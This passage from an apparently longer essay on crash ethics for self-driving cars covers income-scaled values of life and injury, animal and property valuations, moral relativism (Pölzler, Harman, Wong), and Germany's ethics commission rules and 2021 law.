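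Income explains much but not all of this variation. New Zealand is poorer than Australia but has the higher figure. Across 32 countries, Wijnen and colleagues found values ranging from 31 to 166 times annual income per person, so the values for two equally rich countries could differ fivefold because of how researchers designed their surveys.

Most poorer countries have no estimate of their own and borrow one, scaled to their income. For low- and middle-income countries, Wijnen and colleagues propose

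$$\text{VSL}=0.404\times\left(\frac{Y}{5{,}726}\right)^{1.2}$$

in millions of dollars, where *Y* is national income per person. Because the exponent is above 1, a country with half the income gets less than half the value. The evidence is thinnest for the poorest countries. The formula rests on seven middle-income countries, and the team left out studies from Ethiopia and Egypt as outliers because they gave values of $1.2 million and $0.9 million, which were enormous relative to income there. Those surveys may well have misfired, but it means that the low figures for the poorest countries come from an assumption about income and not from the answers of people who live there.

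The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* also scales the value of a statistical life by income, and gets $19.2 million for Luxembourg and about $240,000 for Tanzania, a ratio of 80 to 1. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, recommends separate national values by default but says a group such as the European Union might share one.

### The same injury in four markets

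Suppose a carmaker programs each country's figure into its cars. A car can either hit a parked vehicle, causing $15,000 of damage and hurting nobody, or stay in its lane and risk seriously injuring a pedestrian. Wijnen and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a serious injury is valued at 25% of the value of a death, though published estimates run from 1% to 48%. With their average values for each income group, the car hits the parked vehicle only when the risk to the pedestrian exceeds the percentage in the last column.

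| Income group | Value of a death | Value of a serious injury | Risk of injury that justifies the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $3,320,000 | $830,000 | 1.8% |
| Upper-middle | $680,000 | $170,000 | 8.8% |
| Lower-middle | $120,000 | $30,000 | 50% |
| Low | $30,000 | $7,500 | None |

In the poorest group, the car would choose certain injury to the pedestrian over damage to the parked vehicle. This happens because the price put on injury falls with local income, while an imported car costs roughly the same everywhere. In a choice between two pedestrians in the same country, the same national figure would apply to both and wouldn't affect the decision.

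A carmaker is more likely to use these figures when deciding what equipment to fit. A $100 sensor that prevents one death for every 10,000 cars costs $1 million per death prevented. That is well below the figure for the average high-income country but above the figure for the average upper-middle-income one.

None of this is evidence of descriptive relativism. Tanzanians would pay less for a safer road because they have less money, which doesn't imply that they think a Tanzanian's life matters less. Culture may also influence the figures, but Wijnen and colleagues know of no study that has measured how much.

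There is a decent argument for unequal values when a government spends its own citizens' money. If Tanzania had to pay for every safety measure that Luxembourg would buy, it would have to take the money from clinics and schools, which might save more lives. But the argument assumes that the people who bear the risk also save the money. On the road, the pedestrian often bears the risk while the savings go to the owner of the parked vehicle or the buyer of the cheaper car. If she has a right not to be hit, it is also unclear why the value should depend on how much she could pay to avoid the risk. It could depend instead on how much money she would accept to bear it, which poverty would not limit in the same way.

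### The climate panel's fifteen-to-one ratio

In 1995, economists and governments fought over unequal values for human life in a report on the costs of global warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, was preparing the report. Its economists, who included David Pearce of University College London and R. K. Pachauri of an Indian research institute, had valued the life of someone in a developing country at a fifteenth of a European's or an American's, according to Down To Earth's *Choppy weather at climate meet*. At a meeting in Geneva that July, the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work "contained errors".

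The Independent quoted Sir Crispin Tickell, an environmental adviser to the British prime minister, calling the calculations "ludicrous". Critics also feared that low values for lives in poor countries would shrink the estimated damage and give governments an excuse to do nothing. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a campaign group, told New Scientist (*Global row over value of human life*, 1995) that the economists had valued future lives as if poor countries would stay poor, while the panel had forecast emissions on the assumption that those countries would grow richer. Similarly, a car programmed with a fast-growing country's current value for a life would be using too low a figure after ten years on the road.

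According to Times Higher Education, Pearce replied that the critics did not understand the chapter's methodology. Defenders of such figures usually say that they reflect what people with different incomes would pay and do not rank anyone's worth. One of the chapter's authors told New Scientist that it contained "plenty" to justify action on climate change.

The panel changed its summary to say that the authors would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally. This was a remarkable admission, because the method's defenders had presented it as technical. Global Dashboard's later account, *How much is a life worth?*, says that the authors redid their whole analysis and that the panel has avoided the subject ever since. At least the second claim is wrong, since according to the IPCC (2007), its 2001 report recommended weights based on average global income "in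 order to treat all human beings as equal".

A carmaker could follow that advice and use one figure everywhere, but it would have to decide how high to set it. The OECD's global average is $2.7 million, less than a fifth of the official American value. Cars using that average would protect Tanzanians far better than cars using Tanzania's own figure, but they would protect Americans far less than the US government thinks they should. Using the highest national figure everywhere would leave nobody worse protected, but it would make cars more expensive and journeys slower.

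### What a collision with a deer costs

Road agencies put animals into the same sums. Huijser, Duffield and colleagues (2022), in *Cost–benefit analyses of mitigation measures along highways for large animal species*, estimated the average cost of a collision in North America, in 2020 dollars:

| Cost per collision | Deer | Moose | Grey wolf | Grizzly bear | Cow or horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
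| Vehicle repair | $4,418 | $9,435 | $4,418 | $4,418 | $9,435 |
| Human injuries | $6,116 | $26,811 | $6,116 | $6,116 | $26,811 |
| Human deaths | $3,480 | $46,400 | $3,480 | $3,480 | $46,400 |
| Conservation value | $5,075 | $27,751 | $40,342 | $4,235,770 | No estimate |

The figures for human harm are averages over many collisions. About one moose collision in 250 kills a person, for example, so the risk of death in each is valued at $46,400, which is 0.4% of the American value of a statistical life at the time ($11.6 million). Using the average value for a low-income country would reduce that to $120, and repairing the car would then count for nearly eighty times as much as the risk of death.

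Only the last row puts a value on the animal. It measures what people would pay to know that the species survives and that later generations will have it too, so the value can be very high for a rare animal and very low for a common one. It also depends heavily on whose willingness to pay is counted. A national estimate for wolves in a protected area was about $2 million per wolf, while a regional estimate from the same source was about $23,000. Huijser and colleagues left the national estimate out of their average because it concerned Yellowstone National Park. They also left out the animal's value to hunters, which they thought was probably only hundreds of dollars.

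The table has no market price for livestock either, although a farmer whose cow dies loses what the cow would have sold for at auction. Market prices measure that loss tolerably well, but they work badly for pets, because an owner may spend thousands at the vet to save a shelter mongrel that would cost almost nothing to replace. None of these amounts includes the animal's own suffering, which was Bentham's reason for caring about animals.

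These sums can help decide where to build roadside fences. Huijser and colleagues calculate that fences with underpasses and escape ramps for trapped animals pay for themselves once a road has about 1.5 deer collisions per kilometre per year, if future costs and benefits are discounted at 3%. On 100 kilometres of road just below that threshold, the costs of a fence would exceed its benefits, even though by their figures it would prevent about six human injuries a year and one death every 26 years.

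These figures would be absurd as weights in a planner. A grizzly bear valued at $4.2 million would count for more than a person in the average high-income country, and as much as about eighteen Tanzanians at the OECD's valuation. The bear's figure is the sum of small payments from a great many people, while the Tanzanian's reflects what one person can afford to pay for her own safety.

### Replaceable, needed and sacred things

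Repair cost is also a poor measure of what property means to its owner. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argued in *Property and Personhood* (1982) that some possessions are interchangeable with money and others are bound up with their owner's identity. Insurance can compensate a jeweller for a stolen wedding ring, but the price of a new ring does not restore what a widow loses when hers is stolen. Most parked cars are closer to the jeweller's ring, because money can largely replace them.

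Some people depend on their vehicle for their living. A $500 repair would take a hundred days' income from a street vendor who earns $5 a day, while someone on a good salary would only be annoyed. A utilitarian would count the vendor's loss as much larger, because the money would have gone on food and rent. But a planner that minimised repair bills would hit a vendor's handcart rather than a luxury saloon, because the handcart is cheaper to repair.

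Some property is sacred, and believers may find it offensive to put any price on it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has shown that people often react with outrage when asked to trade a sacred value for money. A roadside shrine may contain only a few hundred dollars' worth of stone and paint, but worshippers may see a deity in it. Indian law recognises this belief more fully than most legal systems do, by treating a consecrated Hindu deity as a legal person who can own property.

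A sacred object does not usually rank above a human life. In Jewish law, saving a life overrides almost every other commandment, including the Sabbath. Sacred buildings don't always take priority over traffic either. In 2009 India's Supreme Court ordered states to allow no new unauthorised temples, mosques or churches on public streets. A car that must hit either a shrine or a person should hit the shrine, and most worshippers would probably agree. But they would have good reason to object if it hit the shrine to avoid scratching a parked car. Engineers could account for this fairly easily, because a shrine stays in one place and a company can mark it on its maps, whereas a camera can't tell whether a van is somebody's only source of income.

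### Whether insurance settles the matter

Insurance often doesn't pay for property damage in India, which undercuts the common argument that such damage hardly matters morally because it is insured. Karol cites a parliamentary committee's finding that nearly 56% of vehicles on Indian roads have no insurance, although the law requires it. NDTV reports a lower figure from the transport ministry, just over 44% in March 2026, based on a database of active vehicles. The compulsory policy covers only harm to other people and their property. Cover for the owner's vehicle is optional, apart from a year's cover that comes with a new vehicle.

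Whether it matters that a rickshaw's owner is uninsured depends on who caused the damage. If a robotaxi is at fault when it hits a parked rickshaw, the robotaxi company or its insurer owes the money whether or not the owner has a policy. But if the robotaxi swerves into the rickshaw to avoid an uninsured lorry that has pulled out, the company can blame the lorry driver, who may be unable to pay. Uninsured vehicles are involved in 22% of Indian road accidents, according to ministry data in the judgment.

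Even a valid claim can take years to settle. Karol notes that more than half of India's motor accident claims have been pending for over four years. A rickshaw driver who waits that long for a replacement vehicle loses far more than the price of the old one.

The better reason to rank people above property is that money can replace a rickshaw but not a leg. This is true with or without insurance, so the uninsured owner's hardship doesn't justify endangering a pedestrian. That hardship does matter when the alternative is a few seconds' delay or a scratch on the robotaxi. It also makes the choice between a dog and a rickshaw harder than in a country where nearly every owner is insured. A company could remove much of the hardship by paying within days for whatever its cars hit and disputing liability with the lorry driver afterwards.

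## Deciding whether local moral beliefs should settle what the car does

If people in one city want a robotaxi to take more care around parked rickshaws than people in another city do, the reason may only be that fewer rickshaw owners in the first city have insurance. A designer therefore needs to know whether moral beliefs really differ between the cities before she asks whether local beliefs should settle what a car does.

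### A check to run before calling a difference moral

In *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, Rachels and Rachels (2019) imagine a poor society whose members refuse to eat cows even when food is short. Their values seem strange until we learn that they believe human souls live on in cows. Everyone agrees that people shouldn't eat Grandma, but "we disagree about whether the cow might be Grandma".

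Circumstances can mislead an observer in the same way. Early Arctic explorers reported that Inuit families killed healthy babies. Rachels and Rachels explain that food was scarce, mothers nursed each child for four years or more, and a mother could carry only one baby when the group moved. Families killed a baby only as a last resort, and adoption was common. Inuit parents cared about their children as much as other parents do but faced choices most parents never have to make.

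In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1978) gives the example of Jack, who ought to drive on the left in England, and Mary, who ought to drive on the right in France. The same principle applies to both, that people should drive on the side that law and custom designate. Harman considers a moral difference between two people fundamental only if a demand applies to one and not the other, and no further moral demand on both explains why, given their situations.

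When a survey finds that people in two countries disagree about what a car should do, researchers can ask again and specify how likely each injury is, what each victim can feel, what the law requires and who pays. If the answers converge, the original disagreement was about facts or circumstances, but if they still differ, the two countries probably have different values.

In a survey by Takaguchi and colleagues, Japanese participants chose to save pedestrians more often than British participants did. Researchers could test whether lower car ownership explains the gap by comparing people without cars in both countries. They should also state in the question that the brakes failed and nobody was to blame, to allow for the publicity about elderly drivers in Japan. The gap would be good evidence that the two groups value pedestrians differently only if it remained after both changes.

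Suppose people in an Indian town want a car to swerve into a parked van to avoid a cow, while people in a Texas ranching town would rather it hit the cow. The question put to them should rule out injury to anyone in the car, because hitting a cow can kill the people inside. It should also rule out uncompensated losses for the owners of the cow and the van, and the possibility of an angry crowd. If the towns still disagree, the reason may be religious.

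Rachels and Rachels would count that as a difference in belief, which is right for their imaginary society. The claim that a dead relative's soul is in the cow is about what exists, and anyone who came to believe it would want to protect the cow too. But many Hindus who revere cows don't think of them as dead relatives. They think of the cow as sacred, which partly means that people ought to protect her. A disagreement about whether cows are sacred is therefore partly moral, so the check can't always classify it neatly.

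Harman gives an example that he thinks would survive the check. Middle-class Americans accept a moral demand not to make animals suffer needlessly. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi people of Arizona in the 1940s, found that they typically did not accept such a strong demand. According to Harman, neither ignorance nor irrationality explains the difference, and neither group accepts a deeper principle that would account for it. One philosopher's fieldwork is limited evidence about a whole people, but if Brandt was right, the two groups would give a dog's pain different weights even after agreeing on all the facts.

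### The relativistic car

Most writers on crash ethics assume that one morality applies to everyone. The philosopher Thomas Pölzler explores the alternative in *The Relativistic Car* (2021). His relativistic car follows the dominant moral beliefs of whichever society it is driving in.

His main example comes from the Moral Machine. A car's brakes fail, and it will kill a boy crossing against the signal if it stays on course, or an adult crossing legally if it swerves. Suppose most people in one society believe the car should kill the boy, and most people in another believe it should kill the adult. If relativism is true, the car ought to kill the boy in the first society and the adult in the second. If universalism is true, and the circumstances are the same, one of the societies is wrong.

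The theories therefore imply different answers whenever societies have different dominant moral beliefs about a case. The theories can also differ when all societies agree, because a universalist may think everyone is mistaken.

Pölzler's evidence that societies differ comes mainly from the Moral Machine. He says that a relativistic car crossing from Russia into China should give less weight to sparing the boy. This would follow from the averages for the two countries' groups, but the averages don't show whether the car should make a different choice, just as they don't in the choice between one child and two old people.

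The two theories also require different justifications. A universalist manufacturer has to defend its ranking with an argument that doesn't depend on what people believe, for example that the ranking saves the most lives or respects everyone's rights. A relativist manufacturer has to show that most people in the society hold the belief behind its ranking, so its main evidence would be surveys or referendums.

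Pölzler thinks the relativistic car would gain wider public acceptance. People are more likely to buy self-driving cars, tolerate them and support laws in their favour if they think the cars do the right thing. Since automation could prevent tens of thousands of deaths a year, faster adoption would save many lives. The relativistic car would also avoid what he calls moral colonialism, in which companies from a few countries, such as the United States, Germany and Japan, impose their values on everyone else.

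He adds that within any one society, these cars would be no less consistent than universalist ones, because they would all follow the same ranking. In a pile-up, they would not work against each other by protecting different people. Their makers would also not have to choose between utilitarianism, deontology and the many other moral theories.

Pölzler worries, however, that relativistic cars could be misused. Udo Di Fabio, who led the German ethics commission on automated driving, has suggested that China might program cars to spare people with high social-credit scores. Relativistic cars would need frequent updates as opinions changed, and someone could hide an illegitimate change in an update. A government could also rig a survey by manipulating the wording or the choice of participants. Even an honest survey would need a representative sample and realistic questions, and it would have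 to be repeated regularly.

Pölzler tentatively concludes that the relativistic car may have better practical consequences and be more feasible. He does not endorse it, because he thinks either relativism or universalism could be true. The version of relativism he finds most plausible sets some universal limits on what a society's beliefs can make right.

His argument about acceptance is good, but it doesn't depend on relativism. A universalist who wants to save lives could also program cars to match local opinion, as long as the local ranking wasn't seriously wrong. The argument about avoiding a choice between moral theories is weaker, because a survey can settle what is right only if relativism is true, and Pölzler thinks nobody knows whether it is.

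His reason for using the beliefs of the society where the car is driving has a similar gap. He says that people there are the relevant judges because their lives depend on the result. The principle is sensible, but relativism doesn't imply it, and a universalist could hold it too.

### Whether ordinary people are relativists

One of Pölzler's reasons for taking relativism seriously is that it is hard to believe that whole cultures are badly mistaken about morality. Rachels and Rachels reply that whole societies have believed the earth is flat, yet nobody concludes that its shape is a matter of opinion. The comparison would be more convincing if there were an agreed way to check moral beliefs, as there is for the shape of the earth.

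Pölzler's other reason is that many ordinary people seem to be relativists. Philosophers used to assume that most people think moral questions have one right answer. To test this, researchers usually describe two people who disagree about a moral question and ask whether both could be right. Pölzler reports that he and the psychologist Jennifer Wright found that many more participants thought both could be right than thought only one could be.

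In a 2011 study, Sarkissian and colleagues asked participants to consider a moral disagreement with someone from their own culture, a member of an isolated tribe or an extraterrestrial. The greater the cultural distance, the less inclined participants were to say that one side must be wrong. People who sound like universalists when they argue with their neighbours may therefore be assuming a shared moral framework that they don't expect foreigners to have.

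Whether people think a moral question has a single right answer also depends on the issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they are more likely to think so about robbery than about abortion, and more likely when they hold a belief strongly or think most others share it. People also give more universalist answers when they are competing with someone than when they are cooperating, and wanting to punish someone seems to make their answers more universalist. Some researchers conclude that many people are relativists about some moral questions and universalists about others.

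Applying these results to cars would be risky. People may see the choice between saving a child and saving two old people as more like abortion, where they expect disagreement, and running someone over to avoid scratching the car as more like robbery. The question is also ambiguous, because someone who says both sides could be right may mean only that neither is unreasonable. Many psychology studies have relied on American students, though some studies of this topic had more varied participants.

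Pölzler argues that a theory of what moral words mean has to fit how ordinary people use them, so widespread relativism would give some support to a relativist theory. This is reasonable for a question about meaning, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a car should save the boy or the adult, because people can be wrong about that, just as they can be wrong about the nature of morality.

### Harman's morality by agreement

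Harman's own relativism doesn't depend on what most people think about morality. In *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman, 2015), the Spanish translation of a 1975 paper, he compares "wrong" with "large". A dog can be large for a chihuahua without being large for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply large. In the same way, he argues, an action can be wrong only in relation to an agreement. Such an agreement, which can be entirely unspoken, exists when the members of a group each intend to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others do too.

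Harman limits this claim to what he calls inner judgements, such as "she ought not to have done that", which imply that the person had a reason to act differently. His example is a contented professional killer, brought up to care only about his criminal "family", who plans to murder a bank manager. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that the killer ought not to do it, because our moral reasons mean nothing to him. We can still call him a criminal and try to stop him.

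The 1978 paper turns this into an argument with two premises. The first is that a moral demand applies to someone only if she accepts it, or would accept it if not for ignorance, bad reasoning or some mental defect. The second is that two people can accept different basic demands even if neither has any of these faults. It follows that different basic moral demands can apply to different people. If an engineer understands everything about dogs, reasons perfectly and still doesn't care whether they live, a demand to protect them may not apply to her.

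Many philosophers reject the premise that a moral demand applies only to people whom it could move in this way. In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, Lomasky argues that telling the killer he ought not to murder anyone is merely pointless, since he won't listen, and that it still makes sense to tell somebody else that the killer ought not to do it. Lomasky contrasts this with telling a station wagon that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian, which makes no sense because a car can't understand or respond to reasons. Most driving software presumably can't either, so a claim about what a self-driving car "ought" to do is a claim about what its makers ought to have built.

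This creates a problem for using Harman's theory to support the relativistic car. What Harman calls inner judgements depend on what the person being judged accepts. If engineers in Germany don't accept the moral code of the country where their cars will drive, then under his theory they have no moral duty to follow it. They might accept a separate principle about respecting other countries' wishes, but they might not.

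Harman also claims that his theory explains why most people think harming someone is worse than failing to help. He argues that everyone benefits from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would lose from an equally strict rule requiring people to help each other. In his view, bargaining between them and everyone else therefore produces a strong rule against harm and a weaker one about helping. This could explain why people hesitate to steer a car into one bystander to save several others.

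Lomasky repeats the philosopher Christopher New's objection that someone who is strong but poor gains little from a rule against harm. Lorry drivers are in a similar position on the road, because a pedestrian can hardly injure them. If road ethics came from self-interested bargaining, these drivers might accept only a weak duty to avoid people on foot. Lomasky thinks each person's right to lead her own life better explains the rule against harm. A pedestrian would then have that right however weak her bargaining position.

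### Wong's limits on which moralities are adequate

In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), David Wong, who grew up in a Chinese American family in the Midwest, describes a disagreement with his mother. She thought that fulfilling one's responsibilities, above all to family, mattered more than the happiness that Americans seemed obsessed with. He half agreed, but he also wanted the freedom to pursue happiness. Wong thinks people on each side of such a conflict can recognise the other side's values and still rank them differently.

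Wong argues that people, who are partly selfish by nature, need morality to cooperate with each other and to lead worthwhile lives. According to *Natural Moralities*, a review of his 2006 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concludes from this that an adequate morality has to require some reciprocity, because nobody can rely on pure altruism. It must make room for family and other close relationships, because people develop their characters and abilities through them. It should also encourage people with different moral views to live together peacefully.

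More than one morality can meet these conditions. Wong thinks that, within these limits, each group's norms settle what is right for its members. On this view, a country that puts saving children first and one that puts saving the most people first could both have adequate moralities. A morality that encouraged drivers to run over strangers for fun would be inadequate, whatever the country's citizens believed.

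Part of Wong's evidence is what he calls moral ambivalence, the experience of seeing that an opposing moral view is reasonable and becoming less sure that your own is the only right one. The reviewer doubts that this is common, because people often admit that an opponent is reasonable without losing confidence in their own view. The reviewer is more convinced by Wong's argument that facts about human nature rule out many moralities but are not enough to single out one.

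A universalist can accept that and still reject relativism. As the reviewer points out, a single morality could require an action in some circumstances, forbid it in others, and sometimes let people choose. One country could then put saving children first while another put saving more people first, without there being two true moralities. Wong replies that someone has to set the priorities, and that groups need to do it because social cooperation would break down if everyone chose separately.

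### A society that favours high-status victims

Suppose a car must hit either an executive or a homeless man, and most people in the country want it to save the executive. Such a preference is plausible, because Moral Machine respondents in all 130 countries leaned towards sparing high-status characters. If a society's dominant belief determines what is right, the car ought to kill the homeless man. Rachels and Rachels make a similar point about the Indian caste system. On this view, an Indian who wondered whether the system was right would only have to check whether it matched her society's code.

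A relativist could reply that the survey did not measure people's real moral beliefs. When Bigman and Gray let British and American participants ignore status, more than four in five did. But Pölzler admits that relativists still have to say whether a "belief" means a first reaction or a considered judgement, and here the two may be opposed. A society could also still favour executives even after careful thought.

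If the engineers in such a society sincerely accepted the ranking, Harman could not say that they ought to have programmed the car differently. But his relativism doesn't apply to judgements about institutions, so an outsider could still call the system unjust.

Wong can go further and object that the homeless man faces extra danger to make executives safer and gets nothing in return, which seems to violate the requirement to return good for good. Some high-status people, such as doctors, do a lot for everyone else, but that is an argument for protecting useful work, which plenty of low-paid people also do. Pölzler also suggests that limits like Wong's could rule out cars that always favour men or white people.

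A universalist can say that the homeless man's life matters as much as the executive's, whatever local people think. This is the most convincing answer, because the homeless man's claim to protection doesn't depend on persuading the people who rank him last.

### A minority inside a country

Suppose 70% of a country's people think a car should never damage property to save a dog, and the other 30% think it should. Relativism based on majority belief implies that the minority is wrong only because it is smaller. If the minority grows, its view stays wrong until it passes 50%. Pölzler asks whether a simple majority should be enough, but a higher threshold would leave many questions without an answer.

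The relativist could instead treat the minority as a society of its own. The review of Wong's book discusses Confucian families in the United States, who belong to an individualistic country and to a tradition that puts family first. Wong could say their values are right by the standards of their tradition. But they are also Americans, so he needs to explain which standards apply when the two sets conflict. If every combination of nationality, religion and region gets its own moral truth, relativism about societies starts to become relativism about individuals.

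That would not help a car, which must drive on a street that all these groups share. The problem is also likely to be typical, because national characteristics explained little in the surveys by Law and colleagues.

The reviewer considers whether a fair procedure, such as open discussion followed by a majority vote, would solve the problem. Such a procedure could give the losing side a reason to accept the result. But losing a vote would not give the dog lovers a reason to think their view of dogs was mistaken, and they could reasonably go on arguing for it.

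### A tourist and a border

A tourist from London steps into a road in Singapore, near a pedestrian crossing she has not noticed. This would be legal at home. Suppose most people in Singapore believe that a car may give less protection to someone who crosses illegally. A relativistic car would follow that belief, even though the tourist never shared it, had no part in forming it and may not know about it.

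According to Rachels and Rachels, the usual relativist answer is that a culture's norms apply to everyone within its territory, as in the proverb "When in Rome, do as the Romans do." That works well for rules a visitor can follow. She can learn to cross at a crossing and be fined if she doesn't. But it is a much less convincing reason for the car to risk her life. Also, if moral truth depends on the standards of whoever is judging, she can truly say, by her own society's standards, that the car wronged her, while people in Singapore can truly deny it.

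A tourist riding in the car is an easier case, even if she comes from a society that puts passengers first. She has no good claim to have the car follow that ranking abroad, because local pedestrians would bear the extra risk. Pölzler's rule gives the right result here, and so does a universalist principle that people shouldn't impose extra danger on others for their own benefit.

Programming cars to follow local moral beliefs requires deciding what counts as a society. Pölzler notes that if societies are as large as the Moral Machine's three groups, a car would need only two settings for age, one for the Eastern group and one for everywhere else. If they are as small as Bavaria, it might need hundreds or even thousands. Large groups also produce strange results at borders. The Moral Machine analysis put France in the Southern group and Germany in the Western one, so a car crossing the Rhine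 from Strasbourg to Kehl would give less weight to protecting a cat once it entered Germany. Yet people on either side of the river may have more in common with each other than with people in Marseille or Hamburg.

A relativist can point out that speed limits also change at borders, and nobody finds that absurd. But a shared principle usually explains why drivers should obey both limits, such as that everyone is safer when drivers follow the posted rule. No similar principle explains why two identical boys in the same circumstances, one on each side of a border, should have different chances of survival. The only explanation is that the people around them think differently, and a universalist will say that this is not a good enough reason.

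### Why relativism doesn't lead to tolerance

Relativism does not by itself require carmakers to respect other cultures, although the fear of moral colonialism makes it attractive to people who want them to. If the moral code of the imaginary country A requires people to protect dogs abroad, A's carmakers act rightly by that code when they override local wishes.

Rachels and Rachels consider an extreme example, the German invasion of Poland in 1939. If the invasion conformed to Nazi ideals, a relativist seems unable to criticise it. They suggest that a relativist could reply that Polish norms applied to the soldiers once they entered Poland. This reply would allow the criticism, but it adds a rule that visitors must follow local norms, which an aggressive society could reject.

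Wong has tried to supply the missing step with his justification principle. Roughly, people should not interfere with others unless they could justify doing so to them, assuming those others were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, a country that values dogs highly may have no argument that a country with different basic values would have to accept, in which case it should not interfere under this principle. This supports tolerance, but only for people who accept the principle. In his 2023 book, Wong likewise says that his case depends on certain values and that tolerance can't be a simple matter of letting others be.

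The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which people who accepted relativism were somewhat more tolerant, and people who saw an issue as objective were less tolerant of those who disagreed about it. Relativism may make people more tolerant, or easygoing people may find it appealing.

### How a universalist can accept local variation

A universalist car need not behave the same way everywhere, because circumstances and conventions can differ between countries. Pölzler assumes that it would, roughly and within local law. In Britain, a driver who flashes her headlights often means "go ahead", while in some other countries she is more likely to mean "I'm not stopping". A self-driving car should use the local meaning in each place for the same reason, which is that misunderstandings cause crashes.

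A self-driving car shouldn't follow every local habit. Driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, as long as everyone does the same. But when most drivers in a town don't stop for people waiting at a crossing, the habit endangers pedestrians and benefits only drivers. A self-driving car there should expect that other cars won't stop, but it should still stop if it can do so without causing a crash behind it.

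A universalist can also accept that several rankings are reasonable. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who thinks there is an objective account of a good human life, allows that there may be more than one correct way to specify a virtue and that the choice may depend on a community's practices. Morality probably doesn't fix the exact amount of damage to a parked car that is worth accepting to save a dog. Perhaps anything from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars is defensible. Different countries could then choose different figures within that range, but none could decide that a homeless man counts for less than an executive.

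In practice, this is close to Wong's position, since both allow local choice within limits, but they differ over what the choice does. Wong thinks a group's norms help make moral statements true for its members, so someone who rejects the local figure for the dog may be mistaken about what is right there. For the universalist, both figures were permissible before anyone chose, and the dissenter just didn't get the one she wanted. She still has a reason to accept the local figure, because a street is safer when every car behaves predictably.

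## Choosing who sets the values: law, expert codes, votes and owners

Somebody has to decide how much damage to a parked car is worth accepting to save a dog, even if several figures are defensible. For now the manufacturer usually decides, and it rarely tells the public what it chose. Governments could instead set the figure themselves, with or without expert advice, put it to a vote, ask a panel to test public opinion against ethical theory, or leave it to the car's owner.

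### The German ethics commission

Germany was the first country to publish official rules for such choices. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a 14-member ethics commission, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), set out 20 rules. Rules 7 and 9 deal most directly with whom or what a car should protect.

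Rule 7 applies to dangers that remain after every technical precaution. It gives human life "top priority" and requires cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. It sets no minimum severity or probability for the injury, so taken literally it puts preventing a person's bruise above sparing a horse. If a dog runs into the road and swerving into a parked car to avoid it would jolt the passenger badly enough to injure her, rule 7 requires the car to hit the dog.

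The commission knew that the rule could backfire. Hitting a road tanker counts only as property damage, but it could cause an oil spill, and other property damage could black out a city. The commission adopted the rule anyway because engineers could already program it and it would work in most cases, while no car could yet apply a better one.

The commission's commentary on Rule 7 ranks some animals above property, though the rule itself doesn't. If nobody can get hurt, saving "highly developed animals" should always take priority over simple property damage whose cost can be calculated, because animals can suffer. On that view, a self-driving car should hit a parked car rather than such an animal, provided its passenger would be unharmed. The commission doesn't define "highly developed", so it is unclear whether a squirrel qualifies, and "always" implies that the priority holds however high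 the repair bill.

Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also bars offsetting victims against each other, and people who create traffic risks may not sacrifice people who don't. But under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which looks like a contradiction.

The commission explains the difference by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may seriously harm a few people, but since nobody knows in advance who they will be, vaccination is in everyone's interest at that point. Similarly, a rule that reduces the number of victims could be acceptable if it lowered the risk to every road user equally. A decision to kill a particular person to save several others is different. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2006 that the state may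 not shoot down a hijacked airliner full of innocent passengers, because that would treat them as mere instruments for saving others.

The condition of equal benefit is hard to meet. A rule that favours larger groups does more for a family of five than for someone who usually walks alone, and it might make that person less safe. The commission also couldn't agree on what to do when several people are already in danger and the choice affects only how many of them die, so it asked for further research.

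Rule 8 also states that no one can program a choice between one life and another so that it is ethically beyond question. That is probably true, but the software must still determine what a car does when it is heading for two people.

Expert codes have advantages. The commission gave its reasons in public, acknowledged where its members disagreed, and protected people whom a majority might vote to sacrifice. But somebody has to choose the experts, and those chosen here included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and the president of Germany's largest motoring club, as well as lawyers, a philosopher, a bishop and the head of the consumer federation. No member represented an association of pedestrians or cyclists, and 13 of the 14 were men.

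A different panel might have emphasized other issues. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by a European Commission expert group, recommends that cars correct for inequalities in vulnerability, for example by giving cyclists more room. It deals mostly with how ordinary driving distributes risk, while rules 7 and 9 are about the last second before a crash.

### What German law kept

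In August 2017, Germany's federal government sent parliament an action plan on the commission's rules (Bundesregierung, 2017). In 2021 it proposed a law on driverless vehicles, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), and parliament passed it within months.

Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If harm is unavoidable and the car must choose between legally protected interests, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If the choice is only between human lives, the system may not weight them by personal characteristics.

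The Act is narrower than the commission's code. It puts human life first, while the code's rule 7 covered any personal injury. It doesn't mention animals, so an engineer deciding whether a dog outranks a parked car must work out the "importance" of each from other laws. Germany's constitution and civil code give animals a separate status from things, which favours the dog, but they don't specify by how much. The Act also omits the code's ban on setting victims off against each other.

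The government says it kept the Act so general because any list of individual dilemmas would be incomplete. That is a fair reason not to list dilemmas, but it doesn't explain why the Act couldn't have ranked animals and property in one sentence.

A 2022 regulation (current text at Verkehrslexikon, an online reference work on German traffic law) fills in some of the details. If a car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside, it may not treat those people's protection as less important. Rule 9 went further and barred the car from sacrificing uninvolved people at all. Under the regulation's wording, a manufacturer could argue that four passengers outweigh one pedestrian, as long as the car would also save four pedestrians rather than one passenger.

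The regulation also gives local governments a say. A driverless car may operate only in an area that the responsible authority has approved after consulting the affected municipality. A town can therefore object to where the cars drive, but it can't ask for them to give animals more weight.

### What other governments have decided

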